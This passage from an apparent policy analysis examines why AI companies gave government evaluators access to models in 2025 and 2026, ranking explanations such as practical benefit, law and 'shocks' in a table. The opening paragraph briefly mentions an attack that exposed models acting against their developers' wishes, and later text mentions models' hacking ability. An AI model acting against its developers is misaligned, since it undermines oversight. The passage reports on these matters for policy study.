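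The Hugging Face attack may also explain the subjects of OpenAI's November agreements. CAISI had mostly tested whether a malicious person could misuse a model, whereas Apollo Research and METR were to look for models acting against their developers' wishes, which is the problem the attack exposed. This match is better evidence of the cause than the timing alone. However, OpenAI was also facing political pressure by then, much of it a result of the same attack.

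A shock can lead to less outside testing rather than more, just when there is most reason to want it. Anthropic responded to its own incidents partly by halting external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That was sensible if the tests were unsafe, but it still reduced outside testing.

### How much do companies' own reasons prove?

Companies write their explanations for particular audiences, so those explanations are weak evidence of their motives. The March 2025 submissions went to an administration that had just revoked Biden's order and wanted to remove obstacles to AI development. Platformer thought Anthropic was presenting AI risks in the language of national security to keep the administration's attention. Anthropic may have sincerely cared about national security, but it had a reason to emphasise it even if it didn't.

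Positions also change with circumstances. Meyer recalled that OpenAI had called loudly for AI legislation a year or two before it proposed a purely voluntary system. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was again calling for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company may have had good reasons for each change, but a researcher relying on its statements would reach different conclusions about its motives depending on the year.

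A statement is better evidence of a company's views when making it could hurt the company. Anthropic took a risk by suggesting to this White House that developers should face compulsory tests, so the suggestion probably reflects its real view. However, Anthropic was already doing such tests, and a requirement might have burdened less prepared competitors more. Google risked nothing by praising government expertise, and for more than a year it had no announced agreement to match that praise.

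### Which explanations fit best?

The ranking differs between the two periods, and for 2026 it also depends on whether the question is about access or publication.

| Explanation | Access in early 2025 | Access in 2026 | Publication in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical benefit of government testing | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hope for, or fear of, federal law | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Commercial interest | 3 | 4 | 2 |
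| State and EU law | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shocks | None yet | 1 | 3 |

Practical benefit explains the depth of cooperation in early 2025 better than the hope of a federal bargain does. A company that only wanted to look helpful could have given CAISI brief access to a finished model. Anthropic also shared unfinished safeguards and internal documents, which exposed its weaknesses and made sense mainly if it wanted to find them. The case for practical benefit over a bargain is weaker for OpenAI, which asked for more in return.

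For 2026, shocks are the leading explanation because the practical benefit already existed in 2025 and had not brought in Google, Microsoft or xAI. The models' hacking ability is the most obvious candidate for what changed. After June, the threat of export controls could also explain why access continued, but its effect is nearly impossible to separate from that of the shock that prompted it.

The ranking for 2026 would change if Google, Microsoft or xAI disclosed that their talks with CAISI began in 2025. Mythos could then only have sped up the talks, and practical benefit or the hope of favourable federal law would better explain why the companies entered them.
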